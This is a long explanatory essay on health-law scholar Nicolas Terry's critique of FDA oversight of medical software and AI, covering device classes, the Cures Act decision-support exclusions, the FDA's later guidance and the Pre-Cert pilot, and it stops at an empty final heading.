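# Nicolas Terry on FDA oversight of AI and machine-learning medical software

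## Medical device law and Terry's measure of thin regulation

Nicolas Terry, a health law scholar at Indiana University, wrote between about 2016 and 2020 on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees health apps, decision-support software and medical artificial intelligence. The FDA decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Now that software can read a scan or warn of a failing kidney, the agency also has to decide which programs count as devices and how closely to examine them. Terry argued that Congress and the FDA were narrowing the range of software under review and loosening the review that remained, though he thought some FDA rules were too strict. He called much of the regulation he saw "thin", meaning that it demanded little, covered few products, or both.

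### The three articles

Terry's case is spread over three law journal articles with rather different targets. The earliest, *Appification, AI, and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle* (2018), grew out of a lecture he gave at the University of Maryland in April 2017. Its title plays on the health policy writer William Kissick's "iron triangle" of access, quality and cost containment, in which a gain at one corner costs something at another. Terry adds a second triangle of automation, value and empathy. FDA review belongs under value, for which he borrows a formula:

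Value = (Quality + Outcomes) / Cost

Terry's measure can't be computed because its terms have no common unit, but it shows that he wants a regulator to have evidence that a new technology is worth its price as well as evidence that it works. By that standard he found little regulation of the health apps people use before they become patients, partly because the FDA had chosen to leave many of them alone. He also complained that the agency allows too few devices to be sold without a prescription, so from the start he criticized the FDA for regulating both too little and too much.

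*Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots* (2019) focuses more on legal categories. US law regulates the safety of health care mainly through two of them, the federal concept of a "device" and the state-law concept of "the practice of medicine", which determines who needs a medical licence. Terry thinks neither is much use for AI that takes over part of a clinician's judgment, and he wants lawmakers to abandon or supplement both. He also objects to sorting products into "safe" and "unsafe" when data protection, transparency and cost matter too. He posted the article in February 2019 and revised it that June, in time to discuss an FDA paper from that spring on algorithms that keep learning.

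Terry set out his model of thin regulation in *Assessing the Thin Regulation of Consumer-Facing Health Technologies* (2020), part of a journal supplement on unregulated health research using mobile devices. The article is about consumer products and gives at least as much space to data protection as to product safety.

As far as can be found, Terry wrote nothing later on the FDA and AI. *A Virtuous Circle* (Terry and Coughlin, 2021) is about health privacy and social solidarity. His judgments therefore come from fairly early in the FDA's experience with medical AI. By January 2025 the agency had authorised almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025).

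### What makes a product a device

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA the power to review devices before sale. A 1938 statute had let the agency act against adulterated or mislabelled devices already on the market, but it did not require makers to submit anything for review first.

Leaving drugs aside, the law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The product's material and complexity don't matter. Terry calls the threshold "lightly defined" and points out that it covers everything from a tongue depressor to a surgical robot. He cites the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who argues that such a piecemeal approach has produced both overregulation and underregulation.

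Whether software is a medical device depends mostly on its intended use, so the law can treat two programs on the same phone differently. *Advancing digital health*, an account of the FDA's work during COVID-19, gives two examples. The video platform a doctor uses for a remote appointment is not a device, so the FDA has no device authority over it. A phone app that diagnoses irregular heart rhythm is a device, and the FDA regulates it according to its risk.

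Because a company writes the claims about its product, it has some control over its own legal position. An app that "helps you understand your sleep" and an app that "detects sleep apnoea" could share most of their code. In 2018, Terry opposed separate regimes for consumer and professional products, arguing that they tempt unscrupulous businesses to adjust their product descriptions.

### Risk classes and routes to market

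Once a product counts as a device, its risk largely determines what the maker has to do. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as the tongue depressor. Their makers must meet general requirements on matters like registration and labelling, but most can start selling without asking the agency. Class II covers moderate risk and adds requirements specific to the type of product. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm and, by default, new kinds of device for which the FDA has no category.

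Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker can often show this without a clinical trial. Equivalence is reassuring only to the extent that the predicate is safe and effective, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Terry worries that for AI this "regulation by predicate" will prolong the use of technological analogies that are less and less relevant.

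A novel device has no predicate, so even a harmless one would by default fall into class III with high-risk devices such as heart valves. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, which lets the FDA put a new low- or moderate-risk device into class I or II. Later products can then use that device as their predicate, so its review shapes what they have to show.

Most class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), the demanding route. The maker must use valid scientific evidence to provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use, which usually requires clinical trials.

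Terry's examples cover all three routes. Arterys, a cloud-based program that analyses heart images, got 510(k) clearance. Terry reports that it took 15 seconds to analyse a case that takes a person half an hour. Two programs from 2018, one for spotting wrist fractures on X-rays and one for detecting diabetic eye disease, went through De Novo. Sedasys, an automated sedation machine, needed a PMA. The FDA turned it down in 2010 and approved it in 2013, but only four hospitals used it, and the manufacturer withdrew it in March 2016 after opposition from anaesthesiologists.

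Terry describes all four products as FDA-approved. This is common usage, but only Sedasys had an approval in the legal sense. "Approved" can mean that the FDA examined trial evidence about the product itself or that it accepted a comparison with another product. Terry's argument needs this distinction because a complaint about light review is much stronger when the FDA relied on a comparison.

### Software, and algorithms that go on learning

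Some medical software is part of a physical device, like the code inside an infusion pump, while software as a medical device (SaMD) performs a medical function by itself, on a phone, a hospital computer or a remote server. Terry stresses that the definition of a medical device has long covered SaMD as well as hardware, and that it applies whether the maker sells to hospitals or directly to consumers.

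A device law that covers software may still not suit it. Medical technology was largely analog when Congress wrote the 1976 law, and *Advancing digital health* notes that software differs from hardware in its design, development cycle and balance of risk and benefit. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, conceded much of this in an April 2018 speech that Terry quotes, saying the agency's usual approach was "not always well suited" to digital health.

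Machine learning widens the gap because a system's safety depends on its training data as well as its code, a difference from traditional devices that Terry singles out. A system that recognises fractures, for instance, derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Two programs with identical code could perform quite differently if one had learned from a broad sample of patients and the other from a single hospital.

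Whether an algorithm keeps learning after its initial training matters even more to the regulator. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its developer changes it. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning in use, so the same input can produce a different output later. Either kind can be simple or complex. A very large neural network is locked if its developer freezes it before release, and a simple statistical model is adaptive if it updates itself with each new patient.

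Suppose an adaptive eye-screening program adjusts itself to the patients at one clinic. In March it might refer someone it would have sent home in January, even though nobody at the company has changed it. The program is now slightly different from the one the FDA examined, and the change could be an improvement or a response to a quirk of the clinic's camera.

All three review routes assume that a product stays the same long enough to be evaluated. That assumption roughly holds for locked algorithms, where the practical question is which updates need a fresh review, but it fails for adaptive ones. Terry, discussing the FDA's 2019 paper, noted that the AI software the agency had cleared or approved up to then used locked algorithms.

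### Terry's two axes

Terry compares regulatory systems by placing them on a graph. The vertical axis is depth, or how much the rules require. The horizontal axis is reach, or how many products, businesses and activities the rules cover. A system can be thin in either depth or reach.

He starts with privacy, where the contrast is clearest. The health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 federal statute, bind most traditional health care organisations and their business associates but seldom cover apps downloaded from an online store. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has very broad reach, but its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices mostly lets it hold companies to their own privacy policies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation scores high on both axes.

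Responsibility for product safety is similarly divided. The FDA oversees most health-related drugs and devices, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a separate federal agency, oversees the great majority of consumer products.

| Regime | Depth | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Arguably the strongest in product safety | Drugs |
| FDA device review | Weaker than drug review | Health products that meet the device definition, including software; shrinking |
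| CPSC | Relatively shallow; mostly bans and recalls of products already proven dangerous | The great majority of consumer-facing products |

The CPSC has some power to act in advance, as with its ban on lead paint, but it mostly waits for evidence of harm. Terry likens its role to the FTC's in privacy.

Terry's graph sorts the regimes but has no units, and he does not try to measure how far apart they are. The graph is useful because it shows how the axes interact. When Congress or the FDA narrows the class of regulated devices, the FDA's rules reach fewer products. An app that drops out of the class is also regulated less deeply, because nobody reviews it before sale and its users must rely on the CPSC and on lawsuits after an injury. Terry saw this narrowing in three places. The FDA had used enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce requirements against some products it could regulate;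 the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had taken some software out of the device definition; and the Pre-Cert pilot was meant to give lighter review to products from developers the agency trusted. Pre-Cert fits the horizontal axis less well than the other two, since a device that gets lighter review is still regulated.

Even the CPSC may be a weaker fallback than Terry suggests. Its statute covers consumer "articles", and an app with no hardware of its own may not be one.

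Terry's main complaint about the depth of FDA regulation is that the agency asks too few questions. It considers whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for a particular use, but not whether the device works better than the alternatives or justifies its cost. It has also been reluctant to examine data protection, although it has issued guidance on security. Terry thinks these omissions matter more as people start to use consumer devices in place of some clinical care, for instance to manage a chronic disease.

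This is a reasonable case for wanting more from the FDA, but it doesn't explain why device review ranks below drug review, because the agency has not traditionally asked about comparative or cost effectiveness for drugs either, as Terry indicated in 2018. The better explanation is that a new drug generally needs clinical trials of its own, whereas a device with a suitable predicate often does not.

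### How far the charge extends

Terry uses "exceptionally thin" to describe only the protection that US data protection and safety law together give users of "consumer-facing devices and products" that depend on, or help with, consumers' collection of health and wellness data. A fertility tracker is a clear example. The criticism does not cover a program that a hospital buys to read its heart scans, however light its FDA review may have been. A smartwatch feature that detects irregular heart rhythm is harder to classify, because it is both a consumer product that collects the wearer's data and a device that the FDA reviews.

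The charge of thin regulation is stronger against privacy law than against product safety law. Terry considers product safety law less open to regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that lighter rules apply. Privacy duties depend on who holds the data, so the same blood-pressure reading can have strong protection in a clinic and very little in an app. Safety duties depend on the type of product, which is harder to change than who holds the data, though companies can still adjust the wording of their claims.

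Terry's criticism of FDA review for medical AI in general is a separate argument, and a milder one on safety. In the 2019 article, Terry argued that "device" is the wrong threshold for regulation and that predicates are a poor guide to new technology. But Terry expected that "something akin to the FDA's risk-based model" would probably be adequate for safety.

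## Deciding which software the FDA regulates: the 21st Century Cures Act exclusions

The FDA's risk-based review covers software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In December 2016, Congress narrowed that definition through section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded five kinds of software.

The FDA had claimed authority over stand-alone medical software since at least 1986, according to Shah's *The Oversimplification of Deregulation* (2017). It issued a draft policy in 1989, withdrew it in 2005 and then mostly decided case by case. In 2013 the agency and its foreign counterparts agreed on a definition of software as a medical device. The software industry feared a broad new programme of regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law.

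### What section 3060 removed

The law professors Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, set out the five exclusions:

- administrative software, for tasks such as billing, scheduling and laboratory workflow
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease
- electronic health records, so long as the software does not interpret the data for diagnosis or treatment
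- software that transfers, stores, converts or displays test results and similar data, again without interpreting them
- some clinical decision support (CDS), meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care

Some of this software was arguably never a device, and the FDA had already said it would not regulate several of the categories. The status of clinical decision support (CDS) software was much less settled, and it also raises most of the interesting AI questions.

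### The four conditions for decision support

A clinical decision support (CDS) function is excluded from the device definition only if it meets four conditions. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance.

Condition 1 requires that the software not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from equipment that tests samples such as blood, or a "pattern or signal" from something like a heart monitor. The FDA can therefore still regulate image-reading AI, including the fracture and eye-disease programs among Terry's examples. The agency takes "pattern" to mean repeated measurements, so software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the condition, while software that uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory can meet it.

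Under condition 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. Symptoms, discharge summaries, many test results and radiologists' written reports qualify. A program may therefore use the written report of a scan but not the scan itself.

Condition 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients therefore remains a device. The FDA also reads this condition as allowing software to offer options for the professional to consider, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Much of the later dispute is about that reading.

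Finally, condition 4 requires the maker to intend that the professional be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, with what data, and how well it performed. The agency also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. It thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition.

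The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring CDS that meets all four conditions back under FDA regulation by issuing an order, after notice and comment, finding that a software function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The CDS exclusion also does not cover software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class, or certain software used with donated blood. Software that fails any of the four conditions is still a device, so the FDA can regulate it without an order.

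### Terry's reading of the Act

In 2019 Terry described section 3060 as a "partial" deregulation and thought it had changed little in practice. The FDA had already issued guidance promising enforcement discretion for most of the excluded products, such as billing software and fitness trackers. Congress also had not settled where the boundary lay, since riskier software, particularly CDS, could still be regulated. The FDA had to return to explaining its approach through guidance.

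A year later, Terry put more emphasis on the trend toward narrower regulation. He wrote that Congress "went further" than the FDA's guidance by excluding wellness software by statute, which shortened the horizontal axis again. He suggested that officials and legislators may have thought many consumer devices were very low risk or worried that overregulation was stifling innovation.

These two accounts are compatible because the Act reduced the FDA's powers much more than its day-to-day work. A fitness app that the FDA ignored in 2015 was still free of review in 2017, but by then the agency could no longer choose to review it. Under enforcement discretion, it could have stepped in if a class of apps started to hurt people. As Evans and Ossorio note, the Act made the hands-off policy mandatory.

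Excluded products are left to the CPSC and to lawsuits after an injury, as Terry says. According to a footnote in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency's guidance on low-risk lifestyle products, anything that meets the device definition is generally outside the CPSC's authority over consumer products, although the CPSC may reach some devices under other statutes. Enforcement discretion can therefore leave users with less protection than the exclusions that worried Terry, because a device that the FDA chooses not to oversee may have no federal safety regulator actively watching it.

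### Watson and the point of "AI primacy"

Terry tests the CDS exclusion on Watson Health, IBM's health care AI business. He cites press reports that IBM lobbied Congress to exempt Watson from device regulation and was partly responsible for section 3060. He presumes IBM's position was that Watson qualified as CDS because it helped physicians with diagnosis and treatment.

Terry expected this argument to weaken as the AI improved. At a point he called "AI primacy", the software would do more than support the doctor, or the doctor would no longer be able to review the basis for its recommendations. The software would then fail condition 3 or condition 4, and the FDA could regulate it. He cited the FDA's 2017 draft guidance, in which the agency said that a recommendation based on non-public information would not meet the review requirement.

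Terry's claim that the argument would "inevitably" lose strength is too strong, because the conditions don't depend on how good the software is. A very accurate program could stay excluded indefinitely if it applies published guidelines and shows how it reached its results, whereas a mediocre program that nobody can check would be a device from the start. Accuracy matters indirectly, because doctors have less reason to check a program that is nearly always right. But condition 4 depends on what the maker intends, so a program could take the leading role in practice without any change in its legal position.

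### Whether doctors can check the software

Evans and Ossorio point out that the maker only has to intend to explain its software to doctors, even if it fails to do so. The FDA judges intent mostly from the maker's own statements and has rarely managed to use evidence of known misuse to prove a different intent. A company might therefore escape review just by telling doctors to verify every recommendation.

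They suggested that the FDA could reject a software maker's stated intent by showing that the program is too opaque for its intended users to understand. The agency need not believe a company that says it intends its product to do something the product cannot do.

How often that would happen depends on the software. Some CDS applies established knowledge, for instance by checking a new prescription against the labels of the patient's other medicines. A doctor who doubts a warning can read the labels. Other CDS infers new knowledge from data, such as the outcomes of earlier intensive-care patients, and uses it to predict whether the next patient will benefit from admission. A machine-learning program like this may have no explanation that a doctor could use. Evans and Ossorio imagine a program that finds that cancer patients with green cars outlive those with red cars. Its forecasts might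 be accurate, but a doctor would have no biological mechanism to assess. More realistically, a prediction could depend on more small, interacting influences than anyone can hold in mind.

They did not want the FDA to treat all such software as unexplainable. Established medical knowledge has flaws, and a well-tested algorithm might do better. Developers would also have little incentive to work on explanations if the agency had already decided that no explanation would be good enough. They preferred that the FDA set a standard. It could list the features of an intelligible explanation, perhaps including a maximum number of variables, or require makers to show the output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made sense.

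Shah also worried about simpler programs, such as drug-interaction checkers. These are easy to understand, but they can produce so many warnings that clinicians miss the important ones. Doctors' ability to review recommendations offers little protection if they have stopped reading them. Shah doubted that deregulation would help innovation, because it gave developers little reason to share their algorithms. Shah proposed minimum safety standards combined with a period of exclusivity for software that went through the FDA.

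### The FDA's guidance from 2017 to 2022

The FDA's first draft guidance on the CDS exclusion, issued in December 2017, dealt mainly with easy cases. The agency accepted that software drawing on published guidelines or drug labels could meet condition 4. Evans and Ossorio were disappointed that the draft did not discuss machine learning.

A revised draft followed in 2019. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the FDA planned to use enforcement discretion for some CDS devices that only informed the care of patients with non-serious conditions. The agency dropped that plan from the final guidance of September 2022, which was also stricter in other ways. Software was a device if it gave the user "a single, specific, selected output or solution" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*) instead of a list of options. Crowell & Moring's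 *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that the FDA also treated high automation and time pressure as signs that software was replacing the professional's judgment, and so failing condition 3. Lawyers at McDermott, in *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022), expected the agency to regulate more CDS products as a result.

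The horizontal axis grew longer for CDS in 2022, two years after Terry had described it as shrinking, because the FDA read the Act's conditions more strictly, even though Congress had not changed them. This supports Terry's 2019 point that the Act left the boundary uncertain, and it counts against the idea that the FDA's reach only contracts.

The CDS Coalition, which includes software developers, health care providers, insurers and patient groups, petitioned the FDA on 6 February 2023 to rescind the guidance (Healthcare IT News, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). The coalition wanted the FDA to accept that excluded CDS can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. It also wanted confirmation that urgency does not automatically make software a device, according to *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Trade Group Pushes Back"*, a page from Epstein Becker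 Green, the law firm that prepared the petition. Thompson, the coalition's lawyer, argued that the FDA was "adding words not found in the statute", since Congress had put no adjective before "recommendation" (*Legal expert*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists). *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) mentions a second petition, also contending that the FDA had gone further than the statute.

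In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy, then its ranking member, took the same side. He objected that the FDA had expanded its authority without showing that the tools were likely to cause serious harm, the finding the Act requires before the government can regulate excluded software. He also asked what evidence the agency had on "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions.

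The petitioners have a better case on single recommendations than on urgency. The Act does not require a list, and a doctor can review one suggestion as easily as five. But a doctor with two minutes to act may not be able to review anything, which is directly relevant to condition 4. Cassidy's argument about the missing finding is weaker, because it applies only to software that meets all the conditions.

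### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the CDS guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected the new version on 29 January. The petitioners got part of what they wanted, as the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

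This policy is enforcement discretion and does not widen the exclusion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. The antibiotic program is therefore still a device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce the device requirements against it. Covington adds that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The omission is awkward because doctors often want to know whether there is only one reasonable treatment.

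The FDA changed its reasoning about urgency more than its results. It now counts time pressure against software mainly under condition 4, where doing so fits the statute better. A sepsis alarm is still a device. A program that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events can benefit from the new discretion, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

The general wellness guidance, also issued on 6 January, matters more for consumers. The FDA may now treat a wearable that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as a wellness product, as long as it uses a non-invasive sensor and the maker intends the readings only for wellness. The maker cannot offer it as a substitute for an authorised device or as a guide to treatment, and must validate any values that resemble clinical ones. The wearable can suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of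 range, but it cannot name a disease or call the reading abnormal. If the maker advertised the same blood pressure estimate for managing high blood pressure, the product would be a medical device that the FDA expects to regulate.

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress excluded wellness software by statute, while the FDA uses enforcement discretion for other wellness products. Neither the exclusion nor enforcement discretion means that anyone has shown a product to be safe or effective.

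Lawyers disagree about how significant these changes are. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* plays down talk of deregulation and says the two documents are not wholesale revisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift, and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. Honigman's view seems right for CDS, where the exclusion has barely changed. The shift is larger for wearables, and it fits Terry's account of a shrinking horizontal axis. Someone with high blood pressure may well act on a wearable's reading, regardless of what the maker says about wellness.

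### A language-model assistant for doctors

A company might sell hospitals an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads a patient's notes and test results, searches the medical literature and answers doctors' questions. The FDA's CDS guidance has no example of such a product, but the conditions apply to each software function separately, so the assistant could be a device for some tasks and not for others.

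| Task | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Lists known interactions between two drugs, with links to current labels | Excluded |
| Ranks possible diagnoses from notes and laboratory results | Excluded only if the doctor can review the basis (condition 4) |
| Names one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable | Device, but under enforcement discretion if it meets the other conditions |
| Interprets a heart trace or a photograph of a mole | Device (condition 1) |
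| Warns that a patient may be developing sepsis | Device (conditions 3 and 4) |
| Recommends treatment directly to patients | Device (condition 3), though other FDA policies may apply |

Ranking diagnoses is the difficult case. Citations let a doctor check whether a paper supports a claim, but they don't show why the model ranked one diagnosis higher or missed another. In a comparable FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, details of the training and validation data, or the main variables behind each recommendation.

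A language-model company could disclose its inputs and publish validation studies. Identifying what drove a particular answer is harder, because the model's explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. The FDA allows other ways of meeting condition 4 and says that some developers may need to run usability tests. Such tests come close to the panel of doctors that Evans and Ossorio proposed.

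An open text box also makes intended use hard to determine, because a doctor can type an urgent question as easily as a routine one. A cautious company might block image uploads and urgent requests, while a less cautious one might only state that the product is not for those uses. If the FDA relies mainly on stated intent, that statement could be enough.

Hospitals that build their own assistant may still face FDA regulation. Thompson and Snyder think doctors who write software for their own practice should be safe from it. They are more doubtful about organisations that hire engineers to write the software, partly because state medical boards are not set up to review software.

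### Lawsuits as the fallback

When excluded software harms a patient, the main remaining check is a lawsuit in state court. In *Liability for Mobile Health and Wearable Technologies*, Terry and Wiley (2016) predicted that "regulation by litigation" would be significant while regulators took a light approach to apps and wearables. They thought existing malpractice and product liability doctrines were adequate, but found little directly relevant case law. In malpractice cases, courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with the customary practice of the profession. This standard could discourage doctors from using a new tool before it becomes customary, and expose them to liability for refusing to use it afterward.

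Evans and Ossorio were more worried about liability. A maker that wants the CDS exclusion has an incentive to tell doctors not to rely primarily on its software. If a doctor relies primarily on it anyway and a patient is hurt, the maker can point to the warning. Evans and Ossorio compare this to off-label use, where a doctor uses a device in a way its label does not cover and generally bears the liability. The comparison is loose because excluded software is not a device, but the warning would help the maker either way. The doctor could be liable for following a program that no regulator has reviewed and that the doctor cannot fully understand.

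Lawsuits also depend on someone discovering that the software was at fault. The FDA's usual system for reporting adverse events does not cover excluded CDS. Evans and Ossorio also feared that vendors would use contracts to stop doctors from discussing faults openly, as some sellers of electronic health records had done. A hospital might then treat an error as a one-off when other hospitals had already seen it.

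## Reviewing developers and overseeing software that changes: Pre-Cert and its successors

Software that still meets the definition of a device often needs FDA review before sale, and its developer may want to change it soon afterwards. According to the FDA, hardware makers modify their devices every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months. In July 2017 the agency launched the Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could review developers more closely and spend less effort reviewing each product.

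### How Pre-Cert would have worked

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a "working model" that the agency published that January, gives the fullest account of the plan. Joining would be voluntary, and products would still have to meet the usual legal standard of safety and effectiveness, but the FDA would change when it gathered its evidence and from whom.

The process would begin with an appraisal of the company, or of a business unit it put forward. Over two to five days, a team would look for excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant watching for problems and learning from them. The company would choose its own performance indicators. One of the FDA's examples measures how quickly changes reach the market and whether users respond well to new features. Those figures might show that a company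 listens to its customers, but they don't measure whether its app gives correct diagnoses.

A company with a proven record of delivering and maintaining products could earn Level 2. Level 1 was for companies with a limited record, including some that had never sold software.

The company would then classify its product by risk, using a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The grid is based on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's output is to the medical decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is type IV, the highest, while software that only informs the care of a serious condition is type I. FDA staff would confirm the company's classification. The risk type and the company's level would together determine how much review a product received, both at launch and when it changed.

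| Risk type | New product | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Shortened review | Shortened review | No review |
| III | Shortened review | Level 1: shortened review; Level 2: no review | No review |
| II | Level 1: shortened review; Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
| I | No review | No review | No review |

In a shortened review, the FDA would skip much of the usual paperwork on how the company develops software, because the appraisal had already covered it. Reviewers would focus on the product's clinical performance, hazards, cybersecurity and labelling, perhaps using a live demonstration or direct access to test logs.

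The rules for changes were the most radical part of the plan. A Level 2 company could have released a major change to software that diagnoses a serious condition without showing it to the FDA first.

In return, the company would monitor its products in use and send the agency regular summaries, perhaps quarterly, of its performance indicators. The FDA did not intend to publish these summaries. Recurring safety problems, a merger or a move into a new clinical field could trigger another appraisal.

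### Terry's changing view

Terry responded within weeks of the launch, in a Health Affairs blog post with two other law professors, Nathan Cortez and Glenn Cohen. In *Questions About The FDA's New Framework For Digital Health* (Cortez, Terry and Cohen, 2017), they saw two large shifts: from review before sale to oversight afterwards, and from the FDA to outside certifiers.

They doubted that the FDA had the legal power to make these shifts. An early House version of the 21st Century Cures Act authorized a new software framework, but the version Congress passed did not. They expected the agency to fall back on nonbinding guidance, which Gottlieb himself had criticized as a weak tool.

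They also wondered where the evidence would come from. According to one report, the FDA cleared 36 mobile health products in 2016, when Apple and Android users could choose from 165,000 health-related apps. Many of those apps were not devices, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but buyers did have little reliable information. The three professors thought that if the FDA was going to rely on oversight after sale, it should have to re-evaluate products at regular intervals.

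Outside certifiers had a poor record. Certification of electronic health records had produced mixed results, and an early scheme for health apps stopped after apps it had certified turned out to have serious flaws. The FDA partly avoided this problem by taking primary responsibility for the 2019 appraisals, though it still hoped to accredit outside appraisers later.

In 2018 Terry expected certification and other "soft law" to become a more important substitute for formal regulation. The same year, Healio's *Experts express concerns about FDA precertification program for health apps* reported on a commentary by Theodore Lee and Aaron Kesselheim, who were worried about Pre-Cert's effect on safety. They thought the program might lead to less rigorous oversight and weaker studies, with uncertain results for patients.

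Terry was more generous to the FDA in 2019. Although he criticized the agency elsewhere in the article, he credited it with having "pushed hard on several fronts" under Gottlieb to modernize its processes. He thought its plan seemed consistent with Nicholson Price's proposal for moderate review before sale and robust surveillance afterwards. But he warned that other recent efforts to speed up device approvals had reportedly relied on less rigorous studies.

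By 2020 Terry's emphasis had shifted to what consumers might lose. He wrote that a certified manufacturer's internal processes served as "a surrogate for traditional agency review", and he expected more consumer devices to escape direct scrutiny as a result. He had also used the word "surrogate" in 2019, but to describe an attempt to make regulation keep pace with software.

The term "surrogate" fits some parts of the plan better than others. The appraisal would have replaced review before sale for a type I product. For a new type III or IV product, the FDA would still have examined clinical performance, and the appraisal would have replaced only the evidence about how the company worked.

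### Participants that nobody had certified

Terry also mistakenly wrote in 2020 that manufacturers "who have been certified" in the pilot included Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The three were among nine companies that the FDA chose in September 2017 to help it develop certification standards, according to Citeline's *'Excellence' In Health-Software Design*. Gottlieb (2017) likewise described the nine as selected "to participate".

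The FDA said in its 2019 plan that it did not intend to precertify any companies during that year's tests. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), published five months after Terry's article, the FDA was still calling its appraisals "mock" and sending every product through the existing routes to market.

The mistake makes Pre-Cert look further along than it was. Taking part had not exempted any Apple, Fitbit or Samsung product from review. Terry's criticism therefore applies to the FDA's plans, and Pre-Cert can't be counted with the Cures Act exclusions as an actual reduction in oversight.

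### The legal problem and the 2022 closing report

In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA with questions about Pre-Cert, including what legal authority the agency had for it. Cortez, Terry and Cohen had raised a similar concern a year earlier. In its January 2019 working model, the FDA conceded that it might need new statutory authority to implement Pre-Cert fully. For the time being, it would test the idea through the De Novo route for novel devices.

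FDA staff ran two kinds of tests. In one, they re-examined submissions the agency had already reviewed to see whether information from an appraisal could replace some of the usual documents. In the other, they took new De Novo submissions from volunteers and compared the ordinary review with a "mock" Pre-Cert package for the same product. The ordinary review always determined whether the product could go on sale.

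The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which gives no count of the products tested and mentions only "few devices". One reason for the small number was that the pilot was limited to nine participants, because federal paperwork law would have required the FDA to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more. Restricting the pilot to De Novo reduced the number further.

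A De Novo decision shapes what makers of later products have to show, so any special rules the FDA wrote for a Pre-Cert participant would also have bound competitors that had never joined the pilot. The FDA could not require participants to provide information beyond what existing law required. They volunteered a good deal of information, but the agency struggled to turn it into a consistent method.

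The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was "not practical to implement" under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. This largely confirms the doubts raised in 2017 and 2018 about legal authority.

New legislation would not have solved every problem, though. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace clinical performance and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Part of the problem was that the appraisers had started without fixed criteria, which made their results too vague to support regulatory decisions. But even with better criteria, diagnostic programs would still need testing, because a well-run company can build one that doesn't work.

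In its 2020 update, the FDA reported that companies monitored usability and product performance, and that many could show they dealt with safety risks promptly. Measures of whether patients' health improved were harder to find. This is a serious weakness in a system that would rely on data collected after sale to make up for evidence it did not collect beforehand.

The pilot was too small to show whether Pre-Cert would have harmed or helped patients, and the program still has some supporters. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving it with more support from Congress.

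### TEMPO: early use under enforcement discretion

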